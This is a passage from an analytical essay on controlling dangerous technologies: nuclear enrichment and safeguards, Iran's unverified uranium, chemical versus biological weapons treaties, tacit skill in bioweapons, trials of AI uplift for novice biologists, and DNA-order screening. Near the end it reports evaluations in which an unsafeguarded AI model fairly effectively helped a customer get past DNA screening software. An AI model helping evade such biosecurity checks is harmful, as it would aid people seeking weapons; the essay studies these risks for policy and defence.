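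The episode also shows that officials can badly misjudge a production barrier. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use the ore it had. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies helped, but the difficulty of making fissile material delayed a superpower that badly wanted a bomb by only a few years.

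### Counting uranium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, relies on an arrangement much like the one that the 1946 consultants rejected. Countries run their own nuclear plants, and the IAEA's inspectors check that they aren't using them for weapons. Why governments accept this is a separate matter, but the method itself exploits a convenient property of the material. As James Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, the quantity of each isotope stays the same everywhere except inside a reactor. In an enrichment plant, then,

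uranium-235 going in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste.

Uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, so a plant that takes in a tonne has to account for about 7 kilograms of it.

Measurements of nuclear material are never exact, and inspectors can check only a sample of it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms remain in doubt, which is ten times the threshold. Critics think the thresholds are too high, because even a fairly unsophisticated country might build a bomb with less.

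Inspectors care about how enriched the uranium is as well as how much there is. Most nuclear power stations use low-enriched uranium, which contains more uranium-235 than natural uranium but less than 20 per cent. Anything above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched, but weapons designers in practice want at least 80 per cent.

Reactor fuel is closer to a weapon than these percentages suggest. Natural uranium contains about 142 other uranium atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Typical reactor fuel, at around 4 per cent, contains 24, so the enrichment plant has already removed 118 of the 142. At 60 per cent, fewer than one remains. Counting atoms is only a rough guide to the effort involved, but it explains why a stock of uranium enriched to well below weapons grade still worries other governments.

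Acton compares safeguards to a burglar alarm. Inspectors can't physically stop a government from taking its own uranium, so safeguards rely on the threat of early exposure. They are of little use if nobody responds to the alarm, or if the government shuts the inspectors out.

### How the barrier fell

Fissile material has become much easier to make since 1945. In *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Milan (2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 was using nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough material for one bomb a year, using gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning.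 The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp puts the price in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

American officials foresaw this. The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges and abandoned them because they kept breaking down. The Soviet Union later got them to work with the help of German and Austrian prisoners. One of the prisoners, Gernot Zippe, went home and told the Americans about it. The US Atomic Energy Commission hired him in 1958 to repeat the work in Virginia, then paid Union Carbide to find out how easily other countries could do the same. According to Kemp, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the technology in 15 months.

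In a secret study from February 1960, Union Carbide's analysts wrote that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant that could supply a few weapons. The plant would need only a modest building, which would be hard to spot in an industrial country, and a tiny fraction of the power that a diffusion plant used. The analysts estimated how long three kinds of country would take to build one, and the company revised the estimates in 1964. The 1960 study appears in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

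| Kind of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of US work | 1964 estimate, with some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it | About 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

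By the 1964 figures, keeping American research secret delayed an industrial country by about three years and an intermediate one by about two. Secrecy had the most effect on the poorest countries, which couldn't build a plant at all without help.

Secrecy was already weakening in 1960, because West German and Dutch engineers were doing unclassified work on centrifuges for civilian power. Commission staff recommended classifying the technology and putting safeguards on exports. The State Department worried that West Germany would refuse, since sudden secrecy might make its neighbours suspect that it was building a bomb. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from a Dutch plant belonging to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium. Pakistan bought the equipment from various suppliers. The United States made what the Archive calls a "half-hearted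 effort" to stop it, because Cold War priorities came first. The technology spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

### Kemp's case for looking at motives

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, asked whether controls on technology could have prevented countries from developing centrifuges. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, the technical requirements of a basic centrifuge, and once-secret studies by the American and British governments. *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with him, gives 21 programmes, perhaps because a country can have more than one. He also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

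He concluded that technology had once been a barrier but that the barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge hasn't changed much, while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. Nearly all states could now build one without foreign help or export-controlled equipment, and other countries would find it very hard to detect a secret plant. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 countries had succeeded without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert*, a news article on the study, reports that 14 had done it with minimal technical and human resources, which may not be quite the same criterion.

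If lack of access no longer stops countries from building nuclear weapons, Kemp argues, governments should pay more attention to why countries want them. Some feel threatened, and others want the status. He would reduce the threats where possible and try to make leaders who seek nuclear weapons into villains at home and abroad.

Kemp studied only countries that had centrifuge programmes. Leaving out countries that looked at the task and never began would tend to make centrifuges seem easier than they are. Acton also sees higher barriers than Kemp does. He estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost a few hundred million dollars or more, even with stolen designs. Kemp's $20 million is for one small plant, while Acton's estimate includes developing the technology. Most governments serious about wanting a bomb could afford either amount, though Acton's would rule out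 almost everyone else.

Acton counted only 14 states with enrichment plants. Three of them (Iran, Pakistan and North Korea) used centrifuges based on technology illicitly acquired from Urenco, and he thought Brazil and India might have done the same. Even if a country could have developed centrifuges alone, several chose to start from stolen or bought technology. A country has little reason to steal what it can easily make, so this is evidence that controls made centrifuges harder for them to obtain.

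Kemp doesn't want to abolish supply-side controls, and his account gives reasons to keep them. They force a country to develop its own centrifuges and solve the problems that follow. They also make it harder to get high-performance centrifuges and to build a bomb without centrifuges. Hindering those other routes matters a good deal because Pakistan is the only one of today's nine nuclear-armed states whose first bombs depended on centrifuges.

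A longer secret programme is also usually riskier for the government running it, because others have more chances to discover it. Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country would need five years if it had some knowledge of American work and eight years if it did not. If foreign intelligence had a 20 per cent chance of discovering the programme each year, the chance of discovery would be 67 per cent over five years (1 − 0.8^5) and 83 per cent over eight. The 20 per cent figure is invented and may be too high, since Iran's programme started well before 2002 but stayed largely secret until then.

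Some governments also fail to build a bomb when they have most of what they need. Libya obtained centrifuge technology through Pakistan but never produced a weapon. Kemp blames Libya's political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, and thinks Iraq may have had the same trouble. A government has to know how to run a long research programme, and export controls make this harder by adding problems for its engineers to solve. It also needs weapon-design skills, which it doesn't gain by building a centrifuge plant.

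### Why only nine?

In 1960 Algie Wells, an Atomic Energy Commission official, thought that 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders had the skills to develop centrifuges. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that he might see 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries in the 1970s. Neither was a firm prediction, since Wells was describing what countries could do and Kennedy a danger he hoped to avoid. Still, the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today are few compared with either man's figures.

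It is hard to explain when countries acquired nuclear weapons by production difficulty alone. If that difficulty had been the main constraint, the number of nuclear-armed countries should have risen quickly once fissile material became easier to make in the 1970s and 1980s. But seven of today's nine nuclear-armed countries had already built or tested a nuclear device by 1980, and only Pakistan and North Korea have joined them since. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Countries such as Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges but never built a weapon.

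This fits Kemp's argument well, but it isn't a clean test because governments tightened export controls and extended inspections in the same decades, after the NPT took effect and India tested a device in 1974. Those measures may have offset some of the effect of better engineering. The slow growth could also mean that the barrier fell less than Kemp believes.

The best evidence that production requirements still matter comes from non-state groups. Terrorist groups aren't bound by treaties or protected by allies, and some would presumably like a nuclear weapon, but none is known to have built one. A group would need uranium, engineers and several undisturbed years in some country, which is much harder to arrange than raising $20 million.

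Alliances, rather than technical difficulty, could explain why few states have built nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks that most countries value their economic and security ties to the United States and other opponents of proliferation more than a bomb. This is plausible for Italy, a NATO member. But Sweden also stopped pursuing a bomb, although it was neutral during the Cold War, and Britain and France built their own weapons despite belonging to NATO. An American guarantee seems to reduce the desire for a bomb without being necessary or sufficient for restraint.

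Norms are harder to assess. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons, and nearly every country has since joined the NPT. Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, thinks members stay in because they don't want an arms race with their neighbours, and that latecomers may also fear being attacked before they finish building a weapon. Both motives are self-interested, but they would produce the same behaviour as a sincere belief that nuclear weapons are wrong. Kemp leaves the causes of restraint for others to study, so his evidence that access is no longer the main obstacle is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of what replaced it.

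Jenkins counts only nine states that are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining the treaty, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. North Korea doesn't fit this account, since it joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, only a handful of the treaty's roughly 190 members have cheated, far fewer than the consultants of 1946 would have expected under inspection without international ownership.

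The difficulty of making fissile material seems to have limited the spread of nuclear weapons mostly in the early years, and mostly among poor countries and private groups. Many rich industrial countries could have built a bomb by the 1960s, so motives explain their restraint better than difficulty does.

### Iran since 2025

In 2014 Kemp named Iran as one of the hard cases, a state that believed it had made enemies of the superpowers. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew were operating. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was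 or whether it held any nuclear material.

According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency also cannot establish how much highly enriched uranium Iran now has or where it is. Its last estimate, for the day the bombing began, was 440.9 kilograms. At an enrichment of 60 per cent, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's threshold for one bomb.

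Neither war nor diplomacy has restored the count. Fighting resumed on 28 February 2026 and damaged nuclear sites again. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that after Washington and Tehran reached an interim deal in June, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran answered that this would happen only after a final agreement. In October Grossi urged Iran at the UN Security Council to grant immediate access, which he called its legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). But Murphy reported in November that the only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites.

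Iran's large plants were easy enough to find that two air forces could hit them. A small plant and a few hundred kilograms of uranium are much harder to find, and are close to what Union Carbide's analysts worried about in 1960. Iran has pledged not to build a weapon, and Grossi said in June that the pledge would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). Removing the uranium from Iran would be the simplest safeguard, but RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Tehran has ruled this out in any deal with the United States. If Iran decided to build a bomb, most of the slow work of enrichment would already be done, so other governments would have less time to respond.

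## Why are chemical weapons inspected and biological weapons not?

Nearly every country belongs to both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. In force since 1997, it set up an agency whose inspectors visit factories and have watched governments destroy their stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons just as completely, but no treaty body has ever kept count of the materials used to make them.

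### The two bans side by side

Both conventions ban substances by purpose rather than by list, because factories need poisonous chemicals and vaccine makers need germs. A member may hold toxic chemicals, germs and biological toxins only of the kinds and in the amounts that its peaceful work justifies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with limits that inspectors can check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them altogether. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers those it makes on a huge scale, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical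 in a year. Above 200 tonnes, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague can inspect the site. The limits for the other two schedules are far lower.

These routine inspections check whether a plant is doing what its government declared. The treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The host may cover sensitive equipment but can't refuse entry. In nearly thirty years no member has demanded one, perhaps because it would be so embarrassing for that member if the inspectors found nothing.

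The biological treaty gave members nine months to destroy any weapons they had, without outside verification. Members are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease, but many don't. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made such a complaint in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. The OPCW employs about 500 people, while the biological treaty's support unit has about four.

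| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Connection with production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Three schedules | None | A chemical has a fixed formula, while germs mutate |
| Declarations | Compulsory for stocks and for plants above set amounts | Yearly reports that many members skip | Armies need tonnes of gas, but a small culture can regrow |
| Routine inspections | Yes | None | The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons |
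| Suspected cheating | Challenge inspection, so far unused | Complaint to the Security Council | A small laboratory can quickly get rid of the evidence |
| Old stockpiles | About 72,000 tonnes destroyed under inspection by July 2023 | Destroyed by their owners, unwitnessed | Depots full of shells are hard to hide |

Most of these differences come from the quantities involved. An army that wants to gas a battlefield needs a large plant, a steady supply of ingredients and somewhere to store the product, all of which leave records that inspectors can compare. Biological equipment is smaller and much more ordinary. Around 2000, a Pentagon team secretly bought commercial equipment and built a small germ plant in Nevada to see whether anyone would notice, and apparently nobody did. The plant cost about $1.6 million and made only harmless bacteria.

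Chemical inspections are also poor at detecting small amounts. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for several more attacks, some of them with chlorine, which is not on the treaty's schedules because waterworks and many factories need it. In March 2018, months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. They had carried it in a perfume bottle, and inspectors of chemical plants are unlikely to find such a small quantity.

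Inspectors can detect a biological weapons programme by counting the materials that go into it. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers than either treaty provides. Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors then learned that it had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 it admitted to a weapons programme. But Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and few governments would accept such inspections voluntarily.

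### Why the inspection protocol collapsed

Members of the biological weapons treaty tried to add inspections. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and some of their vaccine plants. A new agency would have visited a random selection of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

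On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft even with changes. The group worked by consensus, so the draft failed. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate.

The United States argued that visits would reveal too little about cheating and expose too much sensitive information. A plant can make vaccine one month and a weapon the next with the same equipment, so an inspector who finds nothing wrong has learned little about whether the country is cheating. But the inspector might discover a drug company's secrets or how American biodefence worked. The American drug industry opposed routine visits. Chemical manufacturers had been much more cooperative in the 1990s, when they helped negotiators test inspections in real plants and then lobbied the Senate to ratify the chemical weapons treaty.

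Both objections follow from how people make biological products, which supports the view that production requirements determine what governments can control. But politics also mattered in 2001. The new Bush administration disliked several treaties, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and other governments had spent years trying to weaken the draft biological weapons protocol. A U.S. administration more open to treaties might have accepted the draft, though President Clinton's had little enthusiasm for it either.

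Talks have since resumed in a working group that covers seven subjects, including verification, and will report to a review conference in 2027. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group's August session made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but delegates remained divided over exports. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that could contribute to a weapon. After August, one five-day session remained. When delegates met again in December, UN secretary-general António Guterres reminded them that the treaty still provides no way to check compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

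### Trager's rival account

In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2022) puts more weight on the weapons' usefulness in battle. He agrees with *The Tragedy of Productivity* that chemical and biological weapons were easier to ban because both seemed less effective than other weapons. He adds that this made monitoring less important, since a country loses little if a rival cheats by building an ineffective weapon. In his view, the chemical treaty got monitoring and the biological one did not because governments thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield than biological ones.

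By the late 1960s, armies had used gas on a large scale and knew that it worked, at least against unprotected troops, but germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately because an agreement on chemical weapons looked much harder. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 but kept a chemical arsenal. The biological treaty followed in 1972, two decades before governments agreed on the chemical one.

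With only two treaties to compare, though, production requirements and military usefulness predict the same result. Their predictions differ only after 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a large biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty. If governments demand monitoring for weapons that their rivals find useful, they should then have wanted it for biological weapons. Many did, and they negotiated for six years. The talks failed largely over what inspections could find and what they would expose, both of which depend on how biological weapons are produced.

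Trager could reply that the US government still didn't fear a biological attack on its army enough to let inspectors in. That is plausible, and it means that how useful the weapons were and how they were produced probably both mattered. Governments decide how much intrusion to accept based on the threat, but how a weapon is produced determines how much reassurance inspections give them. Chemical weapons were a larger threat, and equally intrusive inspections gave more reassurance about them.

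Trager thinks the ban has some value even without monitoring. Only one country, Syria, has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists can't admit to working on them. He suspects that without the convention some leaders would have used such weapons to terrify their enemies or their own people, though he accepts that nobody can be certain.

### Does a biological weapon need only knowledge?

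If inspectors don't keep biological weapons rare, something else must. Many people worry that nothing does, because germs are cheap and scientists publish their methods. In 2015 Daniel Gerstein, a former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, argued that a single rogue microbiologist might be able to carry out a devastating attack. On this view, making a biological weapon takes little more than knowledge.

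Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that people who hold this view misunderstand the knowledge involved. She interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes and used archives to reconstruct how each was run. She found that scientists who had the right documents and equipment repeatedly failed to reproduce other scientists' work. She expanded the article into a book in 2014, after more than a decade of research that included two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where some of the Soviet facilities were.

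*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, gives several of her examples. The Americans and the Soviets each ran into long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites that their own government owned. One team spent ten years preparing a controversial experiment on bird flu and four more carrying it out. The eight-page article they published couldn't have contained everything that the scientists and technicians had learned in that time.

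Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge into two kinds. People could put the first kind into words, but they usually pass it on only in person, when one notices another's mistake. They can't usefully explain the second kind, so a newcomer has to work beside them for a long time to learn it. Both kinds stay with particular people in particular places, and a programme can lose them when a team breaks up.

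She also blames bad organisation. Soviet planners imposed rigid procedures and strict secrecy, and staff responded by trying to look correct, sometimes by faking results. The American programme suffered from repeated reorganisations, poor coordination and low priority. Secret programmes suffer most, because people who are barred from talking to one another can't share what they know. Even an unverified treaty therefore slows weapons work somewhat, because making the work illegal pushes it into hiding.

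MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about nuclear weapons, whose designers also rely on judgement they can't fully write down. For example, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, Britain took more than five years to get from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. But someone trying to build a nuclear weapon must also obtain fissile material. In biology, the need for skill is a larger part of the barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that skill is also harder to acquire in biology, because living things, unlike uranium, behave unpredictably.

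### What Aum Shinrikyo could and couldn't make

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that had money and trained staff but not enough skill. In the summer of 1993, the sect sprayed its anthrax from the roof of one of its Tokyo buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have become ill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the sect lost practical knowledge when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

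The same sect did manage to make sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. For this group, the weapon that required more industrial equipment was easier to make, which is evidence against the idea that fewer production requirements always mean an easier weapon. Sarin was also easier to control in principle, because the sect had to build a dedicated plant and buy large amounts of chemicals, but the Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet come into force.

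Aum's failure with biological weapons is limited evidence of how other groups would fare. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain that wouldn't have been dangerous even with perfect technique. Aum was also an eccentric organisation whose leaders were in a hurry, and a calmer group might do better.

### Counter-evidence from 2001 and from the Soviet Union

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had done it alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

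If the FBI was right, one microbiologist working alone carried out a deadly attack, though not a catastrophic one. That doesn't refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, since Ivins had decades of experience, a well-equipped laboratory and a dangerous strain, and so already had everything that Aum lacked. But it does make trained specialists a concern. If skill is the barrier, the number of people capable of an attack is roughly the number of specialists with access to the right laboratories. Governments can vet those people but can't be sure of every one.

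The Soviet programme makes the skill barrier look less reassuring. Moscow greatly expanded the programme after signing the 1972 treaty, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In her introduction to the roundtable, Lynn Eden cites an estimate that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. Those figures come from press coverage of a defector's account and deserve some caution, but nobody doubts that the programme was enormous. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that the government blamed on contaminated meat.

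Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the Soviet programme produced poor results for the money. That may well be true, but an inefficient programme can still make enough to kill millions, and a rich state can make up for missing skills with more staff and time. The Soviet case also weakens the idea that large plants are easy to detect, because much of the programme looked from outside like a pharmaceutical industry. American officials suspected a violation for years, but the world learned how large the programme was only after senior scientists defected, the first of them in 1989.

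### Can AI supply the missing skill?

A terrorist group can't spend like a superpower, but since 2023 it has been able to consult large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models answer many laboratory questions better than experts do. If tacit knowledge is partly the advice an experienced colleague would give on noticing a mistake, an AI model might be able to provide it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that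 together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The virus was harmless. Staff gave safety training but didn't explain the equipment or say which materials to use.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent, so they overestimated the effect of AI and underestimated how hard the work was.

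The AI group did better on smaller measures. About 69 per cent of its members grew cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all five tasks suggests that AI multiplied the chance of finishing the central three by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. In the internet group, seven novices per hundred finished those three tasks, so the estimate would mean about nine per hundred with AI, with a plausible range from five to sixteen.

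That range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers difficult, since participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, keep a secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. But it may understate how much AI can help, because participants had only four hours of training in using it and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model.

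One result counts against the tacit knowledge argument. The researchers expected novices to find growing cells hard because it takes clean technique and visual judgment, yet more than half of each group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can apparently replace some, though not all, of what people learn by working next to an expert.

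The novices struggled more with a task that began with planning on a computer, where AI should have been most helpful. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks to find out why. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right DNA pieces for this task. Only 12 of them succeeded, so clumsy handling looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people took a workable plan to the bench, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded.

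The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the others might not have done as well even with a good plan. Still, bad advice explains much of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current AI.

### Newer models, but few laboratory trials

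Computer-based tests show much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on eight sets of digital tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says OpenAI's latest model scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology questions, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. The model scored only about three points higher than the previous version, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological ability.

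AI companies now accept that their models could help amateurs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* rated a model "High" for biological and chemical capability in July 2025, and the company gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating this November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic was somewhat unsure, but did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. It had already called that second judgement much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5, which it thought could give significant help to well-resourced attackers if the model had no safeguards.

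Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model to plan difficult research. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but doubts that tests like this would reveal a dangerous jump before it happened. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, wants more tests with human participants and risk assessments by outsiders.

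None of these later tests put a novice at a laboratory bench. The AI company Reflection asked novices to write plans with its Beam model or a competing model, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither gave material help. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the trial had few participants and one extreme result, so it can't rule out much. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included a simulation in which the model ran laboratory work itself. If real robots could do the same, a user's manual skill would matter less.

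AI has probably already lowered the skill barrier for planning and troubleshooting. Only one large trial has tested whether it does the same for laboratory work, and the models it used are more than a year old. Nobody has tested whether AI can help a secretive group organise itself, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks many programmes fail to do.

### Screening DNA orders

If skill becomes easier to get, governments have more reason to watch what an attacker still has to buy, such as DNA. Many biologists now send a gene's sequence as text to a company, which builds the DNA and ships it to them, instead of copying the gene from a living organism. In principle, someone could order the genes of a virus without ever having a sample. A fairly small number of companies do most of this work, so their order desks could serve as a control point.

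A company that screens DNA orders uses software to compare each order with known sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist decides whether it matters. Often it doesn't, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA, since an order that would be normal from a vaccine laboratory could be suspicious from a private address.

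Gene suppliers began screening voluntarily. Several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and the group estimates that its members make about 80 per cent of the world's synthetic genes. Companies that don't screen save money and avoid annoying their customers, so the suppliers that do have often asked governments to require all suppliers to screen.

Governments have been slow to require screening. At the start of 2026, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union had a law requiring every supplier to screen. Britain had published guidance. The United States had issued a framework in 2024 that used research funding instead of a law, under which federally funded scientists would buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.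 The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening.

A legal duty to screen orders would still leave gaps. Screening software can only recognise what it was designed to detect, and a supplier doesn't normally know what a customer has ordered elsewhere. AI may make the software easier to evade. SecureBio tests whether AI agents can help a customer get past it, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards did fairly well. Every version with the safeguards used in the public release refused to help. Screening also doesn't cover germs that someone already has, so it wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme or the anthrax letters.

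Desktop synthesisers could move the control point because they let a laboratory make DNA on its own bench, without ordering it from anyone. So far they mostly make short pieces, but they are improving. The manufacturer can vet buyers and build screening into the machine, perhaps by having it check each sequence online before starting. But a machine lasts for years, its owner can sell it, and someone with enough time alone with it may be able to disable the check. Regulators would have to keep track of every machine as well as the companies that sell DNA. That would still be far easier than watching every biologist, provided regulators start while there are few machines.

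## Can a technology be controlled when it needs only information?

Screening DNA orders works only if an attacker has to buy DNA. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, predicted that the most dangerous new technologies would soon require no materials that governments could monitor in this way. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, was writing about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought people would need only knowledge to use them, not "large facilities or rare raw materials" such as uranium.

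He also feared that these technologies could reproduce, so that one germ or self-copying robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up certain lines of research altogether. He admitted that checking compliance would take something like biological weapons inspections on an unprecedented scale, mostly in commercial laboratories.

### What became of Joy's three technologies

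Joy's claim has held up best for genetics. DNA synthesis is now cheap and doesn't need a large facility, although making a virus still takes hands-on skill.

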